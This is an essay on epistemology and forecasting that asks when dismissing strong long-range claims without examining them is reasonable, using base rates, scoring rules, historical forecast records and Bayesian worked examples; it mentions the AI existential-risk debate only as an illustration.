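# Rejecting Strong Claims About the Distant Future Before Examining the Argument, and When That Is Reasonable

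## What does it mean to reject a claim before examining the argument?

People often reject predictions about the distant future without studying the reasons for them. Someone hears that humanity may die out this century, or that its descendants will settle the galaxy and live there for billions of years, and answers at once that the idea is silly, that prophets are always wrong, or that nobody can know. Philosophers, psychologists and forecasters disagree about when it is sensible to answer strong claims this way. A strong claim is one that would, if true, mean a very large departure from how the world has been, and that its backers state with substantial confidence or give a substantial probability. The distant future here means ten or more years ahead. Examining a claim means checking the premises, steps and evidence of the particular argument offered for it. A screening heuristic is a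 rule for accepting or rejecting a claim without examining it, based on its surface features, source or type.

In *Superintelligence* (2016), a talk on his website Idle Words, the programmer and essayist Maciej Cegłowski imagines strangers in robes at the front door who believe that a UFO will reach Earth in two years and that humanity has to get ready. The householder questions them for an hour, gets a good answer every time and ends up a believer. Yet the visitors wear beads, live on a remote compound and speak in unison, and anyone with ordinary experience of life would recognise a cult. Cegłowski tells the story to defend not accepting an argument even when one cannot answer it. The argument he opposed was that superintelligent machines could destroy humanity.

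Nearly everyone would send the visitors away, but rejecting their claim can mean declining to spend time on it, giving it a low probability, or asserting that the argument for it fails.

### Declining, doubting and refuting

Declining to hear an argument is a decision about how to use one's time, and it doesn't require an opinion on the conclusion. A householder with dinner on the stove may turn away robed strangers who want to talk about UFOs because an hour with them is unlikely to be worthwhile. David Krueger, a machine learning researcher, made the same point about colleagues who ignored the case that AI might wipe out humanity. In *A list of good heuristics that the case for AI x-risk fails* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk), he observed that even giving an argument "the time of day" takes effort, so researchers have to use heuristics to choose what to look at. He thought they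 should not refuse a well-made case from a person they respect, but he was unsure whether they owed the subject any attention after seeing a few headlines.

Giving the claim a low probability means holding a belief about the world, which events can show to be wrong. If the UFO lands, the householder who put the chance at one in a million was badly mistaken about UFOs, but the one who only wanted to get back to the stove was not. A person can judge the claim improbable without hearing the argument, since everyone already knows a lot about UFOs and cults.

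Asserting that the argument fails is a statement about the argument, and it takes knowledge of what the argument is. A householder who shut the door at once does not have that knowledge. One who listened for an hour has it, and found no error. Neither is in a position to tell the visitors that their reasoning is bad at such and such a step. Both may say something weaker. The conclusion of a valid argument is at least as probable as all its premises taken together:

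P(conclusion) ≥ P(premise 1 and premise 2 and … and premise n)

So anyone who gives the landing one chance in a million must believe either that the argument is invalid or that its premises have at most one chance in a million of all being true. They can believe this without having identified the fault.

Cegłowski's talk also gives an example of a proper refutation. Before the first atomic bomb test in 1945, someone at Los Alamos asked whether the explosion might set the atmosphere on fire, because two nitrogen nuclei can fuse and release energy. The physicists analysed the reaction and found a satisfactory margin of safety. They could explain why the argument for catastrophe failed because they understood the relevant physical laws fairly well.

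But anyone who examines a claim eventually has to dismiss some possibility as too absurd to need disproof. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, discussed this in *Absurdity Bias, Neom Edition* after a reader objected to his mockery of Neom, a Saudi plan for a skyscraper as tall as One World Trade Center and as long as Ireland. He replied that if he calculated that the project would cost ten times its budget, he would be assuming that the Saudis cannot build ten times more cheaply than everyone else. If he supported that assumption with a survey of Saudi building costs, he would still be assuming that they are not hiding some marvellous construction technology.

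Alexander therefore saw nothing wrong with stopping early when describing Neom to readers who already agreed with him. He objected to writers who claim to settle a live dispute and then resort to ridicule. When he was young, he read a book of apparent scientific evidence for extrasensory perception, looked for rebuttals, and found only people laughing at it. His own rule was not to exaggerate how much thought had gone into his verdict. Someone who can honestly say only "I haven't looked into it" would break that rule by saying "the argument is worthless".

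### The rules people apply

Seven screening heuristics come up again and again in reactions to long-range claims.

- It sounds absurd. The absurdity heuristic treats a claim as false because it is unlike anything familiar: a man hears that his great-grandchildren will live to a thousand, and laughs.
- Such predictions always fail. A reader who remembers several dates for the end of the world pays no attention to the next one.
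- Every generation thinks its own time special. Someone hears that this is the most important century in history and replies that there have been hundreds of centuries, nearly all of which must have been something less.
- It resembles religion or fiction. Cegłowski calls the belief in a coming superintelligence a religion, since it features an all-powerful, all-knowing being and several routes to immortality.
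- Its advocates gain from it. A company that sells emergency rations forecasts a famine, and the customer discounts the forecast.
- The chain of reasoning is too long. If a prediction needs ten independent steps to go right and each has a 90% chance, the whole has a chance of about 35%.
- Nobody can know. Asked which countries will exist in the year 2300, most people shrug.

These rules justify different responses. If similar predictions have usually failed, or the claim depends on a long chain of steps, there is reason to assign it a lower probability. An advocate who profits from a claim deserves less trust, but whether a famine comes does not depend on whether the person predicting it sells rations. If nobody can know what will happen, a confident denial is as unjustified as a confident prediction. "Nobody can know" may justify not examining the argument, but people often use it as though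 it showed the claim to be false.

Krueger's own list has eight entries, which overlap with these and add, among others, that only outsiders voice the concern and that nobody can describe concretely how the harm would happen. He wrote the entries in the voice of a newcomer and thought many of them rested on misunderstandings. One commenter under his original post disagreed that knowing the subject dispels them, since he knew the arguments and still found six of the eight compelling. A person can therefore use the same observation first to decide whether to examine an argument, and later as evidence to weigh alongside what the examination found.

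### Priors, base rates and the two views

In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the grantmaking foundation Open Philanthropy, tried to explain why some claims feel too wild to be likely. He suggested that there is usually a simple, relevant way of looking at such a claim that makes it very improbable, whatever the arguments for it. For example, when a founder says her startup will be the next Google, a listener may find no flaw in the plan, but hardly any of the vast number of startups become anything like Google.

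In that example, the other startups are the reference class, the set of past cases used for comparison with the new one. The share of them that became giants is the base rate. The listener's prior is the probability he gives the founder's claim before he considers the evidence in question. The base rate is one good source for that prior, and he can then ask what is different about this startup.

How far an answer should move him depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable that piece of evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. The founder's confidence has a ratio close to 1, because founders of doomed companies are confident too. A queue of paying customers has a higher one. The rule for combining the two comes from probability theory:

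odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

To put invented numbers on the example of the visitors, suppose the householder starts with a one-in-a-million chance that a UFO is on its way. If an argument without visible flaws is ten times as probable when a UFO is coming as when it is not, an hour of listening to one should raise the chance to about one in 100,000. If practised recruiters nearly always have such an argument ready, it is about equally probable either way, and hearing it should change almost nothing. The burden of proof is how much evidence a claim needs, given its prior probability, before it deserves belief or action. To bring this householder even to fifty-fifty, the visitors would need evidence that is about a million times as probable if a UFO is coming as if it is not.

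The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky called a forecast based on the details of the case an inside view, and one based on how similar cases turned out an outside view. *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993) gives the standard example. In 1976 Kahneman was on a team in Israel writing a school curriculum on decision making. After about a year, he asked each member to write down how long a complete draft would take, and the estimates ranged from 18 to 30 months. He then asked the team's curriculum expert to recall other teams at the same stage. The expert said that about 40% of them had given up and that none of the rest had finished in less than seven years. He also rated their team slightly below average. The team carried on and finished about eight years later.

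Kahneman recalled in *Beware the ‘inside view’* that the expert's estimate had been as hopeful as everyone else's. The expert knew the history of the other teams but had never connected it with his forecast. Kahneman and Lovallo describe a general habit of treating the problem at hand as unique and neglecting the statistics of the past. Kahneman attributed the accuracy of the expert's figures to luck and based his case for the outside view on general grounds, on the condition that the forecaster chooses the reference class properly. Details of the particular case can then adjust the estimate. If we know only that a woman lives in New York City, we guess that she is of average height for women there, but we guess higher if we learn that her son plays centre for his school's basketball team.

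Small experiments support the same conclusion. *Inside/Outside View*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, reports a study of Japanese students who expected, on average, to finish their essays ten days before the deadline. They finished one day before it, which was also when they said they had usually finished in the past.

Cegłowski's householder does something looser than this. He judges his visitors by their robes, beads and compound, without working out how many door-to-door prophets have been right. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Taboo "Outside View"*, Daniel Kokotajlo complained that the term had spread from reference classes to trend extrapolation, deference to crowds and distaste for whatever sounds like a doomsday cult. He guessed that only about a fifth of uses still involved a reference class, and he wanted people to drop the phrase. The wider use is now too common to ignore, so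 "outside view" also has to cover judgements based on a claim's source and setting. But Kokotajlo is right that the narrow method's good reputation does not extend to these other uses. The curriculum and the essays are evidence for consulting the outcomes of closely similar cases, which doesn't show that a dislike of robes is reliable.

We can test whether a person's habit of rejecting claims before examining the argument is reliable by checking their calibration, the match between the probabilities they state and how often the events happen. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which she announced a 70% chance. Alexander notes that if the things a person calls 1% likely come true a third of the time, that person is too quick to dismiss claims as absurd.

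### Why distance in time matters

The UFO claim is an easy case because the UFO is due in two years, when the visitors and the householder will both find out who was right. That also means it isn't really a claim about the distant future. If the visitors had named a date two hundred years away, neither they nor the householder would live long enough to find out.

Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein came from rival schools of research on intuition, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) they agreed on two conditions for trusting a professional's intuition. As Klein explained in an interview with McKinsey Quarterly, the situation must be predictable enough for intuition to be useful, and people must get feedback on their judgements so that they can improve them. Claims about the next century may or may not meet the first condition, but they plainly don't meet the second.

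In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Luke Muehlhauser (2019) describes how hard it is to find evidence on the accuracy of forecasts of ten years or more. A proper experiment would take at least ten years to produce a result, so he looked at old forecasts. As far as he could tell, nobody connected with even the most prominent studies had ever gone back to check them. Many of the forecasts were too vague to check. In 1964, for example, forecasters predicted "reliable" weather forecasts between 1972 and 1988 without saying how accurate a reliable forecast is. Few forecasters had stated how confident they were, so nobody can measure their calibration. A forecaster who is right half the time is well calibrated only if she claimed about 50% confidence.

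A promise to score forecasts later does not fully solve this. Hoga and Lehmann (2026), in *Time preference effects in forecasting*, studied events that can happen at any time, such as a large volcanic eruption, where the forecaster gets her score when the event occurs or when the period runs out. People care less about a reward in twenty years than about one next year. Under a standard scoring rule, a forecaster who feels that way does best by reporting

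G = (p + qr) / (1 + qr)

where p is the probability she really believes, q is the chance that the event comes early, and r is how much extra she values an early reward. With p at 75%, q at 50% and an early reward worth twice a late one (r = 1), her best report is about 83%. In data from a real forecasting tournament, Hoga and Lehmann found strong evidence that forecasters do respond to this incentive. That is a reason to shade down forecasts that some upheaval will come soon. It has much less bearing on whether the upheaval will ever come.

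People learn what counts as absurd from salesmen, cults and boastful founders, whose claims mostly prove true or false within a few years, and people who believe the false ones suffer for it. Nobody, including sceptics, has had the same practice with claims about the year 2200. If a sceptic dismisses fifty such claims and five turn out to be true, the sceptic will never find out.

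## What do the track records of predictions and of dismissals show?

The target dates of many twentieth-century predictions have passed, and a few researchers have checked how accurate those predictions were. Hardly anyone has done the same for dismissals, which are recorded mainly in anecdotes about famous people who were wrong. So there is rough evidence on whether long-range predictions nearly always fail, and much weaker evidence on whether claims that sound absurd nearly always turn out false.

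### How often long-range predictions come true

In 1967 Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist turned futurist, and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which listed a hundred technical innovations they considered very likely before the century ended. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had eight experts from a range of scientific fields independently rate each forecast on a five-point scale: "Bingo" (a remarkable prediction that had come true), "Okay", "Not Yet", "Oops" and "What?". About 45 of the hundred forecasts averaged "Okay" or better, which counted as accurate.

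The experts gave their highest ratings to the forecasts of cheap worldwide communication, business use of computers, satellite broadcasts to the home and many uses for lasers. They gave their lowest to those of human hibernation, mining with nuclear explosives and inexpensive defence against ballistic missiles. When Albright sorted the forecasts into nine fields, about 80% of those on computers and communication were correct, compared with less than about half in every other field.

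Kahn and Wiener had expected to do far better. They wrote that they would "probably agree with about 90-95 per cent" of the estimates. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, considered whether they meant something weaker, since many of the items are so radical, but decided that they probably didn't. Kahn and Wiener described the 25 "less likely" innovations on a second list as even-money bets, give or take a factor of five, or between about 17% and 83% likely. They must therefore have thought everything on the main list more than 83% likely. If so, they were hugely overconfident. Muehlhauser added that nobody had asked other experts in 1967 what they expected, so it is hard to say how difficult the forecasts were. Some forecasts, such as the one about new techniques for keeping fit, were also too vague for people to agree on whether they had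 come true.

A prediction on this list could miss because its date was wrong, even if the idea was right. The experts reserved "Not Yet" for things that might still happen, and an innovation that arrived in 2010 would have counted as a miss. A reader in 1967 who doubted the dates had a better case than one who thought the innovations impossible.

Individual futurists have done much worse. Dan Luu, an engineer and blogger, took names from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and graded predictions old enough to check. He put the accuracy of the inventor Ray Kurzweil at 7%, the physicist Michio Kaku at 3% and the business author Patrick Dixon at 10%. Several others, including Alvin Toffler, who wrote *Future Shock*, had been too vague for Luu to score.

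These figures depend heavily on who marks the predictions. Kurzweil claims an accuracy of 86%, and admirers repeat the figure. One of them wrote that 115 of 147 predictions had proved correct and that 12 more were off by only a year or two. Luu marked the same list and got 7%. He worked alone and stopped about halfway through Kaku's book, but he also explained where some of the predictions went wrong. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that medicine was adding almost half a year to life expectancy every year, and that within ten years it would add more than a year every year. He had rounded up the actual gain, which Luu found was about 0.2 years per year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide, and then extrapolated. Luu also found that much of the worldwide gain came from reducing unusually early deaths.

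Luu thought that the poor predictors tended to apply one big idea, such as exponential growth, to every subject and seldom reviewed their mistakes. The people he found more accurate knew a field deeply. But he picked those people from memory, so the contrast is suggestive at best.

The hit rates for such predictions range from 3% for Kaku to about 80% for Kahn and Wiener on computers and communication, so it is an exaggeration to say that they always fail. The rates do suggest that a futurist's confidence is a poor guide to whether a prediction will come true.

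### Why hit rates are hard to interpret

Muehlhauser looked for better evidence in his 2019 review for Open Philanthropy and found little. The obstacles included vague wording, missing probabilities and forecasters' failure to check their own work. Even a precise forecast can be hard to score. Someone predicted in 1980 that 400 cities would have more than a million people in 2000, but the available sources gave figures for other years, so the checkers had to guess.

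A bigger problem is that a hit rate means little unless we know how hard the questions were. A forecaster can be right every time by making only easy predictions, such as that the world will have more than five billion people in ten years. To tell whether she has any skill, we have to compare her forecasts with a simple alternative, such as a poll of educated people at the time or a straight continuation of the trend. Muehlhauser found that past studies rarely allowed this comparison. They also gave forecasters little reason to try hard, and without a controlled trial nobody could tell which methods had helped. He wasn't sure that old forecasts resembled the ones his own organisation had to make.

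These problems weaken the case against long-range prediction as much as the case for it. Muehlhauser observed that most people who argue about the question cite a few forecasts that look prescient or a few that look foolish, depending on their side.

Statistical comparisons of many forecasts are a partial remedy. Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, tested nine attributes of forecasts and found that only two made a statistically significant difference to accuracy. Forecasts for the near future were more accurate than forecasts for later dates, and quantitative methods did better than qualitative ones. Experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, while quantitative methods were best at predicting when. Fye and colleagues also found that forecasters were as likely to expect an event too late as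 too early, which counts against the assumption that futurists always promise things too soon.

Open Philanthropy commissioned a follow-up on longer-range forecasts from one of the same researchers. In *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, Mullins (2018) set out to verify at least 400 long-term forecasts, but she treated each as a claim that some event would first occur in about a certain year. Many forecasts don't make that kind of claim. For example, a 1980 forecast that the world population would be 6.35 billion in 2000 is more naturally judged by how far off the figure was. Muehlhauser advised readers not to draw any major conclusion from the results.

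Two famous cases show how a rule about the type of prediction can go wrong even when it works half the time. In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. Farmers raised their yields, and starvation on that scale did not occur. In 1980 the economist Julian Simon bet Ehrlich that five metals of Ehrlich's choosing would be cheaper ten years later, after adjusting for inflation. All five were, and Ehrlich lost. The bet didn't directly test the famine forecast, but the result counted against his wider belief that a growing population would soon make resources scarce.

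Climate projections show that environmental alarms are not always false. Zeke Hausfather and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (2020), compared 17 projections of global temperature, published between 1970 and 2007, with later measurements. Ten were consistent with the measurements. Modellers also had to guess how much carbon dioxide and other pollution people would emit, and when Hausfather and colleagues corrected for errors in those inputs, 14 of the 17 matched. The modellers worked from a well-tested physical mechanism, which a reader could discover only by looking at how they had reached their numbers.

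### Forecasts with probabilities attached

People often cite the psychologist Philip Tetlock for the claim that the accuracy of expert forecasts declines toward chance about five years out. Muehlhauser, working for Open Philanthropy, looked at the underlying scores and found a smaller decline than he had assumed. Tetlock had also collected some forecasts for much longer periods, but most of these could not be checked until 2022.

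In *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored forecasts that 13 people made in 1988 and 34 people made in 1997 for the following 5, 10 and 25 years. Both groups gave probabilities that particular countries would declare themselves nuclear powers and carry out a test explosion. The 1997 group also judged whether particular borders would change or regions would break away. Tetlock and colleagues chose these subjects because they change slowly. They wanted questions that were easier than who would be the American president in 25 years, but harder than whether Iceland would build a nuclear bomb.

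They scored each forecast with the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the stated probability and what happened:

Brier score = (f − x)²

Here f is the forecast, and x is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and a person who always says 50% gets 0.25. Within 25 years, 12% of the questions about nuclear weapons ended in a change. A sceptic who said that no country would ever acquire nuclear weapons would therefore have scored about 0.12 on the 25-year questions, while the specialists in nuclear proliferation scored about 0.05.

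When specialists put the chance of a new nuclear power above 50%, they were wrong 23% of the time, against 45% for the other forecasters, so they didn't achieve their results by raising alarms everywhere. The specialists had no advantage in forecasts about borders, where their average score was 0.097 and everyone else's was 0.092. Both groups still beat a rule that repeated the true base rate, which nobody could have known in advance.

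*Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a later paper on this research, reports another measure, AUC, which is the chance that a forecaster gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen event that happened than to one that didn't. Guessing yields 0.5. On the 25-year nuclear questions, the specialists reached 0.97 and the generalists 0.89. The paper's explanation for such high scores over so long a period is that most of the questions were probably easy, and that the forecasters may also have been unusually good.

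Tetlock and colleagues acknowledged their study's weaknesses. The samples were tiny, forecasters spent about a minute on each country, and the answer scale jumped from zero to 10%, so 65% of all answers were zero. The period was also fairly calm. The result does refute the view that nobody can forecast anything in world politics 25 years ahead. But it provides little support for forecasts of unprecedented events, because the study covered countries acquiring nuclear weapons and changing their borders, which had happened many times before.

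### Dismissals that went wrong

In a speech in September 1933, Ernest Rutherford, the physicist who had discovered the atomic nucleus, said that anyone who expected to get power from transforming atoms was "talking moonshine". Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in London, read a newspaper report of the speech and soon had the idea of a chain reaction, in which one neutron splits an atom, releasing two more neutrons. Physicists in Chicago achieved a chain reaction in 1942, and a reactor first generated electricity in 1951.

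In *Overconfident Pessimism*, Muehlhauser used Rutherford's remark and Wilbur Wright's confession that in 1901 he had told his brother Orville that people would not fly for fifty years. The brothers flew two years later. Muehlhauser had noticed that scientists often agree that the future is hard to predict and then state confidently that some difficult technology is more than fifty years away. He suspected a double standard, in which saying that a machine will not arrive soon feels as cautious as doubting that it will, even though the first is a confident prediction. He thought Wright had seen no way to solve the problem of flight and had mistaken his own ignorance for evidence that the solution was far off.

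The science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke sorted such mistakes into two kinds in *Profiles of the Future* (1962). He called it a "failure of nerve" when a person has the relevant facts but refuses to accept the conclusion they support, as when some scientists declared space flight impossible even though the equations for it were already available. He called it a "failure of imagination" when a crucial fact is still missing. Rutherford's mistake looks more like a failure of imagination, since nobody discovered nuclear fission until 1938.

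Rutherford and Wright are strange examples to use against people who dismiss claims without examining them, because they knew the arguments better than almost anyone alive. They went wrong by moving from "I can't see how to do this" to "nobody will do this for a very long time", and studying a subject evidently doesn't prevent that mistake. Their cases are a warning about extreme confidence, whether or not the person has examined the argument.

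The case of Lee de Forest is closer to a rejection on sight. In 1913 American prosecutors accused de Forest, a radio inventor, of fraud for selling shares in his Radio Telephone Company. Part of the charge was that he had promised to send the human voice across the Atlantic "before many years", which they called absurd and deliberately misleading. The jury acquitted de Forest but convicted two of his business associates, and in 1915 engineers sent speech from Virginia to Paris. An investor who had dismissed the whole thing as a swindle would have been wrong about radio but reasonable not to buy the shares.

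For every story like this there must be many correct dismissals that nobody retells. In 1981 the physicist Gerard O'Neill predicted many space colonies by about 2010, but anthologies don't include the people who were right to laugh at him. The economist Bryan Caplan has come out ahead on every prediction that Luu scored, largely by betting against other people's rash forecasts and otherwise predicting very little change. One commenter on *Overconfident Pessimism* asked how Muehlhauser could call people overconfident without counting the pessimistic predictions that came true. Muehlhauser conceded the point and withdrew the accusation against the scientists he knew. He still held that they contradicted themselves if they claimed both to know little about the future and to know that a technology was at least fifty years away.

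### Does "absurd" do worse than "I don't know"?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and artificial intelligence, accepted in his 2007 essay *Absurdity Heuristic, Absurdity Bias* that a sense of the absurd is often useful, since most things that sound as absurd as an egg unscrambling itself do not happen. But he described three circumstances in which it misleads people.

- They know the laws underneath. Most objects fall, so a balloon that rises sounds absurd, but anyone who can calculate the forces on a helium balloon should trust the calculation.
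- They have other abstract evidence that ought to count for more. Yudkowsky's example was the finding, as he described it, that extra spending on medicine has no net effect on health. People reject it because everyone knows that medicine cures.
- Surface appearances do not stay the same over the period in question. A person's feeling for what is normal comes from the present, and Yudkowsky thought that the look of the world changes too much over fifty years for that feeling to be of use.

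He did not think that everything was possible. As far as he knew, none of the developments that would have astonished people in the nineteenth century had violated conservation of energy, which physicists already knew in 1850. A commenter objected that nuclear reactions do violate the law as people understood it in 1850, and that physicists preserved it by counting mass as a form of energy. So even the safest grounds for calling something impossible have needed some revision.

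Yudkowsky then claimed that over the last few centuries the absurdity heuristic had done worse than "maximum entropy", meaning the most noncommittal set of probabilities, such as 50% each for a question with two possible answers. He wrote that people who cried "absurd" would have done better to say "I don't know".

A commenter replied that Yudkowsky was looking only at things that had sounded absurd and then happened, so the people who dismissed them were bound to be wrong. A fair comparison would cover everything those people called absurd, including what never happened.

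We can make the dispute precise with the logarithmic score, which penalises a forecaster according to the probability she gave to whatever actually happened:

penalty = −ln(probability given to what happened)

A person who always says 50% has a penalty of 0.693 every time, whatever happens. Suppose that a dismisser who says "absurd" means a probability of 1%. If the claim turns out false, she had given 99% to the truth and her penalty is only 0.010. If it turns out true, the penalty is 4.605. Let s be the share of the dismissed claims that come true. Her average penalty equals that of the person who always says 50% when

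4.605s + 0.010(1 − s) = 0.693

which gives s ≈ 0.149. She does worse than "I don't know" only if more than about 15% of the claims she dismisses come true. If "absurd" means 0.1%, a true claim costs her 6.908 and a false one 0.001, and the threshold falls to about 10%.

The average penalties for four stated probabilities look like this:

| Share of dismissed claims that come true | Always says 50% | Always says 5% | Always says 1% | Always says 0.1% |
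|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| 5% | 0.69 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| 10% | 0.69 | 0.35 | 0.47 | 0.69 |
| 20% | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.93 | 1.38 |

Nobody has compiled a list of everything that people called absurd in, say, 1900, so the share that came true is unknown. The commenter who challenged Yudkowsky remembered a list of predictions from that year, about half of which had come close, but these were things that somebody had expected to happen, a very different selection from claims that people dismissed. If dismissed claims did that well, the share would be far above 15% and Yudkowsky would be right.

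Luu's futurists are a harder test, since many of their predictions were extravagant. A reader who gave 1% to each prediction in Kaku's book would have had an average penalty of about 0.15, far better than the 0.69 from tossing a coin. On these lists, Yudkowsky's claim is false for a reader who gives 1%. Of Dixon's predictions, 10% came true, so a reader who gave each one 0.1% would have scored about the same as someone who tossed a coin. In all three cases, a reader who gave 5% would have beaten one who gave 1%, though only slightly for Kaku.

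Confident predictions can also score badly by the same arithmetic. If Kahn and Wiener gave each of their hundred innovations a 90% chance, and 45 of them arrived, their average penalty was about 1.31, nearly twice what they would have received for giving each a 50% chance.

The choice of scoring rule also matters. Under the Brier score, which never exceeds 1, a person who says 1% does worse than one who says 50% only when more than about 25% of the dismissed claims come true. Tetlock and colleagues prefer the logarithmic score for catastrophes because it heavily penalizes forecasters who give a tiny probability to something that then happens. In 1997 they had asked how likely it was that somebody would use a nuclear weapon in combat. The proliferation specialists said 5% for the next ten years and 11% for the next 25, while the others said 13% and 18%. No such attack occurred, and the specialists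 had the lower average penalty, 0.09 against 0.21. Tetlock and colleagues then recalculated as if a nuclear war had broken out before 2007. The specialists' penalty rose to 3.21 and the others' to 2.63. They pointed out that we cannot tell from 25 years of peace whether the annual risk was 5% and the world was lucky, or whether the risk was a billion times smaller.

The commenter who had criticized Yudkowsky later returned to the argument and insisted that a claim's strangeness is some evidence against it. But he agreed with Yudkowsky that strangeness alone can never justify a probability as low as 1% for a prediction about the distant future.

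### How low should the starting probability be?

We can give a detailed, dated prediction a low starting probability without any theory about futurists. If a thousand different things could happen, and only one of them will, most of them must be improbable. Kahn and Wiener wrote that their own "surprise-free" scenario, which continued existing trends, might have less than one chance in a hundred and still be more likely than any of the other 999 possibilities. "I don't know" also can't always mean 50%, because nobody can consistently give 50% to each of several predictions that exclude one another.

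A long run of failures is another good reason for doubt, but it cannot by itself show that the next prediction's chance of success is very close to zero. Suppose a sceptic has seen 300 comparable predictions fail and none succeed. If 1% of such predictions come true, a run like that still has about a 5% chance of occurring (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05). To rule out a rate of 0.1% with the same confidence, she would need about 3,000 failures in a row. No study of long-range forecasts has close to that many, and people also disagree about which past predictions are comparable. Someone who wants to say "one in a million" needs further knowledge, such as a law of physics or the sheer number of alternatives.

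Doubts about a date also shrink as the period grows. If an event has a 1% chance each year, independently of other years, its chance of happening at least once in a century is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

Tetlock and colleagues found that forecasters who gave an event a 10% chance or more over five years mostly raised their estimates too little when the period grew to 10 or 25 years. The proliferation specialists in the study put the chance of nuclear weapons being used in combat between 1997 and 2097 at 40%. If the risk were the same in each of those 1,200 months, it would be about 0.04% a month. Someone who dismisses a prediction that it will happen in a particular month will therefore almost certainly be right, but that is no reason to dismiss the 40% estimate.

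## When is a strange claim worth the cost of examining?

A very improbable claim can still deserve an hour's attention if the reader can easily spare the hour and a lot depends on whether the claim is true. People often answer strange claims with "extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence". That is a rule about what to believe, but people also use it to decide what to read.

### From miracles to odds

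*Do Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence?* (Deming, 2016) traces the saying to eighteenth-century arguments about miracles. In 1740 the English clergyman Arthur Ashley Sykes wrote that an account of extraordinary facts is less credible without extraordinary proof. The Scottish philosopher David Hume generalized the point in his 1748 essay on miracles, arguing that testimony loses force as the reported fact becomes more unusual. He held that testimony can establish a miracle only if "its falsehood would be more miraculous" than the miracle (Modern History Sourcebook). When someone reports that a dead man came back to life, we should ask which is less likely, the resurrection or a false report.

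In *Philosophical Essay on Probabilities*, Pierre-Simon Laplace describes an urn that holds a million balls, only one of them white. A witness who tells the truth 999 times in 1,000 announces that somebody has drawn the white ball. Over a million draws, this witness would correctly announce a white ball about once and falsely announce one about a thousand times. So even with such an honest witness, the chance that the ball was white is only about 1 in 1,000.

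The sociologist Marcello Truzzi said that he had turned Hume's and Laplace's remarks into the modern phrase. The astronomer Carl Sagan made it famous in *Broca's Brain* (1979), though a contributor to the American Dialect Society's mailing list found Sagan's wording in the Washington Post of 16 December 1977 (*extraordinary claims extraordinary evidence*). Sagan still wanted scientists to examine extraordinary claims. As Deming points out, he wrote that scientists should pursue the extraordinary, thought some research on reincarnation deserved further inquiry, and organised scientific conferences on UFOs.

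Others have been less willing to examine strange claims. In 2007 a group of geologists proposed that a comet or asteroid had struck North America 12,900 years ago and caused a sudden cooling. They had found glass spherules, iridium and signs of widespread fires in the sediment. Two critics called this an extraordinary claim and warned that taking "spectacular stories" seriously would reduce science's credibility. Deming thought such critics used the saying "extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence" to protect the majority view.

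Deming wanted to reserve the word "extraordinary" for claims that a mass of observations directly contradicts. Every dropped stone is evidence that stones don't float in air, but not that aeroplanes can't fly, because aeroplanes have wings and engines. This is a good warning against careless comparisons. But Deming also thought that a million contrary observations call for a million and one on the other side. The strength of evidence depends on its likelihood ratio, not on the number of observations. We multiply the prior odds by this ratio to get the odds after the evidence.

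"Extraordinary evidence" is evidence with a very high likelihood ratio, and it can look ordinary. *Carl Sagan was wrong*, an essay published by the Institute of Art and Ideas, even concludes that ordinary evidence is enough. *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity* (Kaas, 2013) gives the example of running into someone you know in a foreign country. The prior odds against it being that person may be billions to one, but you are soon nearly certain, because hardly anyone else would look and talk like that.

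### What an expert and a layperson can learn from the same book

Suppose a plant scientist publishes a book arguing that a new fungus will destroy nearly all the world's wheat within fifty years. Before considering the book, a reader gives this one chance in 1,000. Alarming claims attract clever advocates whether or not they are true, so suppose someone would have produced a persuasive argument with probability 0.9 if the claim is true and 0.3 if it is false. The book's existence then has a likelihood ratio of 3, which raises the odds from 1:999 to 3:999, a probability of about 0.3%.

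An expert on crop disease who reads the argument would find nothing wrong with it 80% of the time if the claim is true and 5% of the time if it is false. (The first figure is below 100% because experts sometimes object wrongly and true claims sometimes have bad arguments behind them.) If she finds nothing wrong, the likelihood ratio is 0.80/0.05 = 16. A layperson would also find nothing wrong 80% of the time if the claim is true, but he would miss the flaw 60% of the time if it is false, so his ratio is only 0.80/0.60, or about 1.3.

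| Who reads the book | Probability before reading | After finding no flaw | After finding a flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.3% | 4.6% | 0.06% |
| Layperson | 0.3% | 0.4% | 0.15% |

Examining an argument is only as useful as the examiner's ability to find errors in it. A layperson who carefully reads an entire book and finds it completely convincing should still be almost as doubtful as when he started, because most false arguments of this kind would have convinced him too. Scott Alexander uses the term "epistemic learned helplessness" for accepting this about oneself and declining to be persuaded.

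We can multiply these ratios only if, among true claims and among false ones, the expert is as likely to miss a flaw in a persuasive argument as in an unpersuasive one. This independence probably fails in practice, since an argument can be persuasive because its flaw is hard to see. If she would miss the flaw in 20% of persuasive arguments for false claims, rather than 5%, her ratio drops to 4 and her approval raises the probability to only 1.2%.

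The same caution applies to second opinions. If a second expert were equally reliable and made mistakes unrelated to the first expert's, her approval would raise the chance from 4.6% to about 43%. But if the two trained in the same laboratory and share the same blind spots, their opinions together should count for closer to one independent opinion than two.

### How many hours to spend

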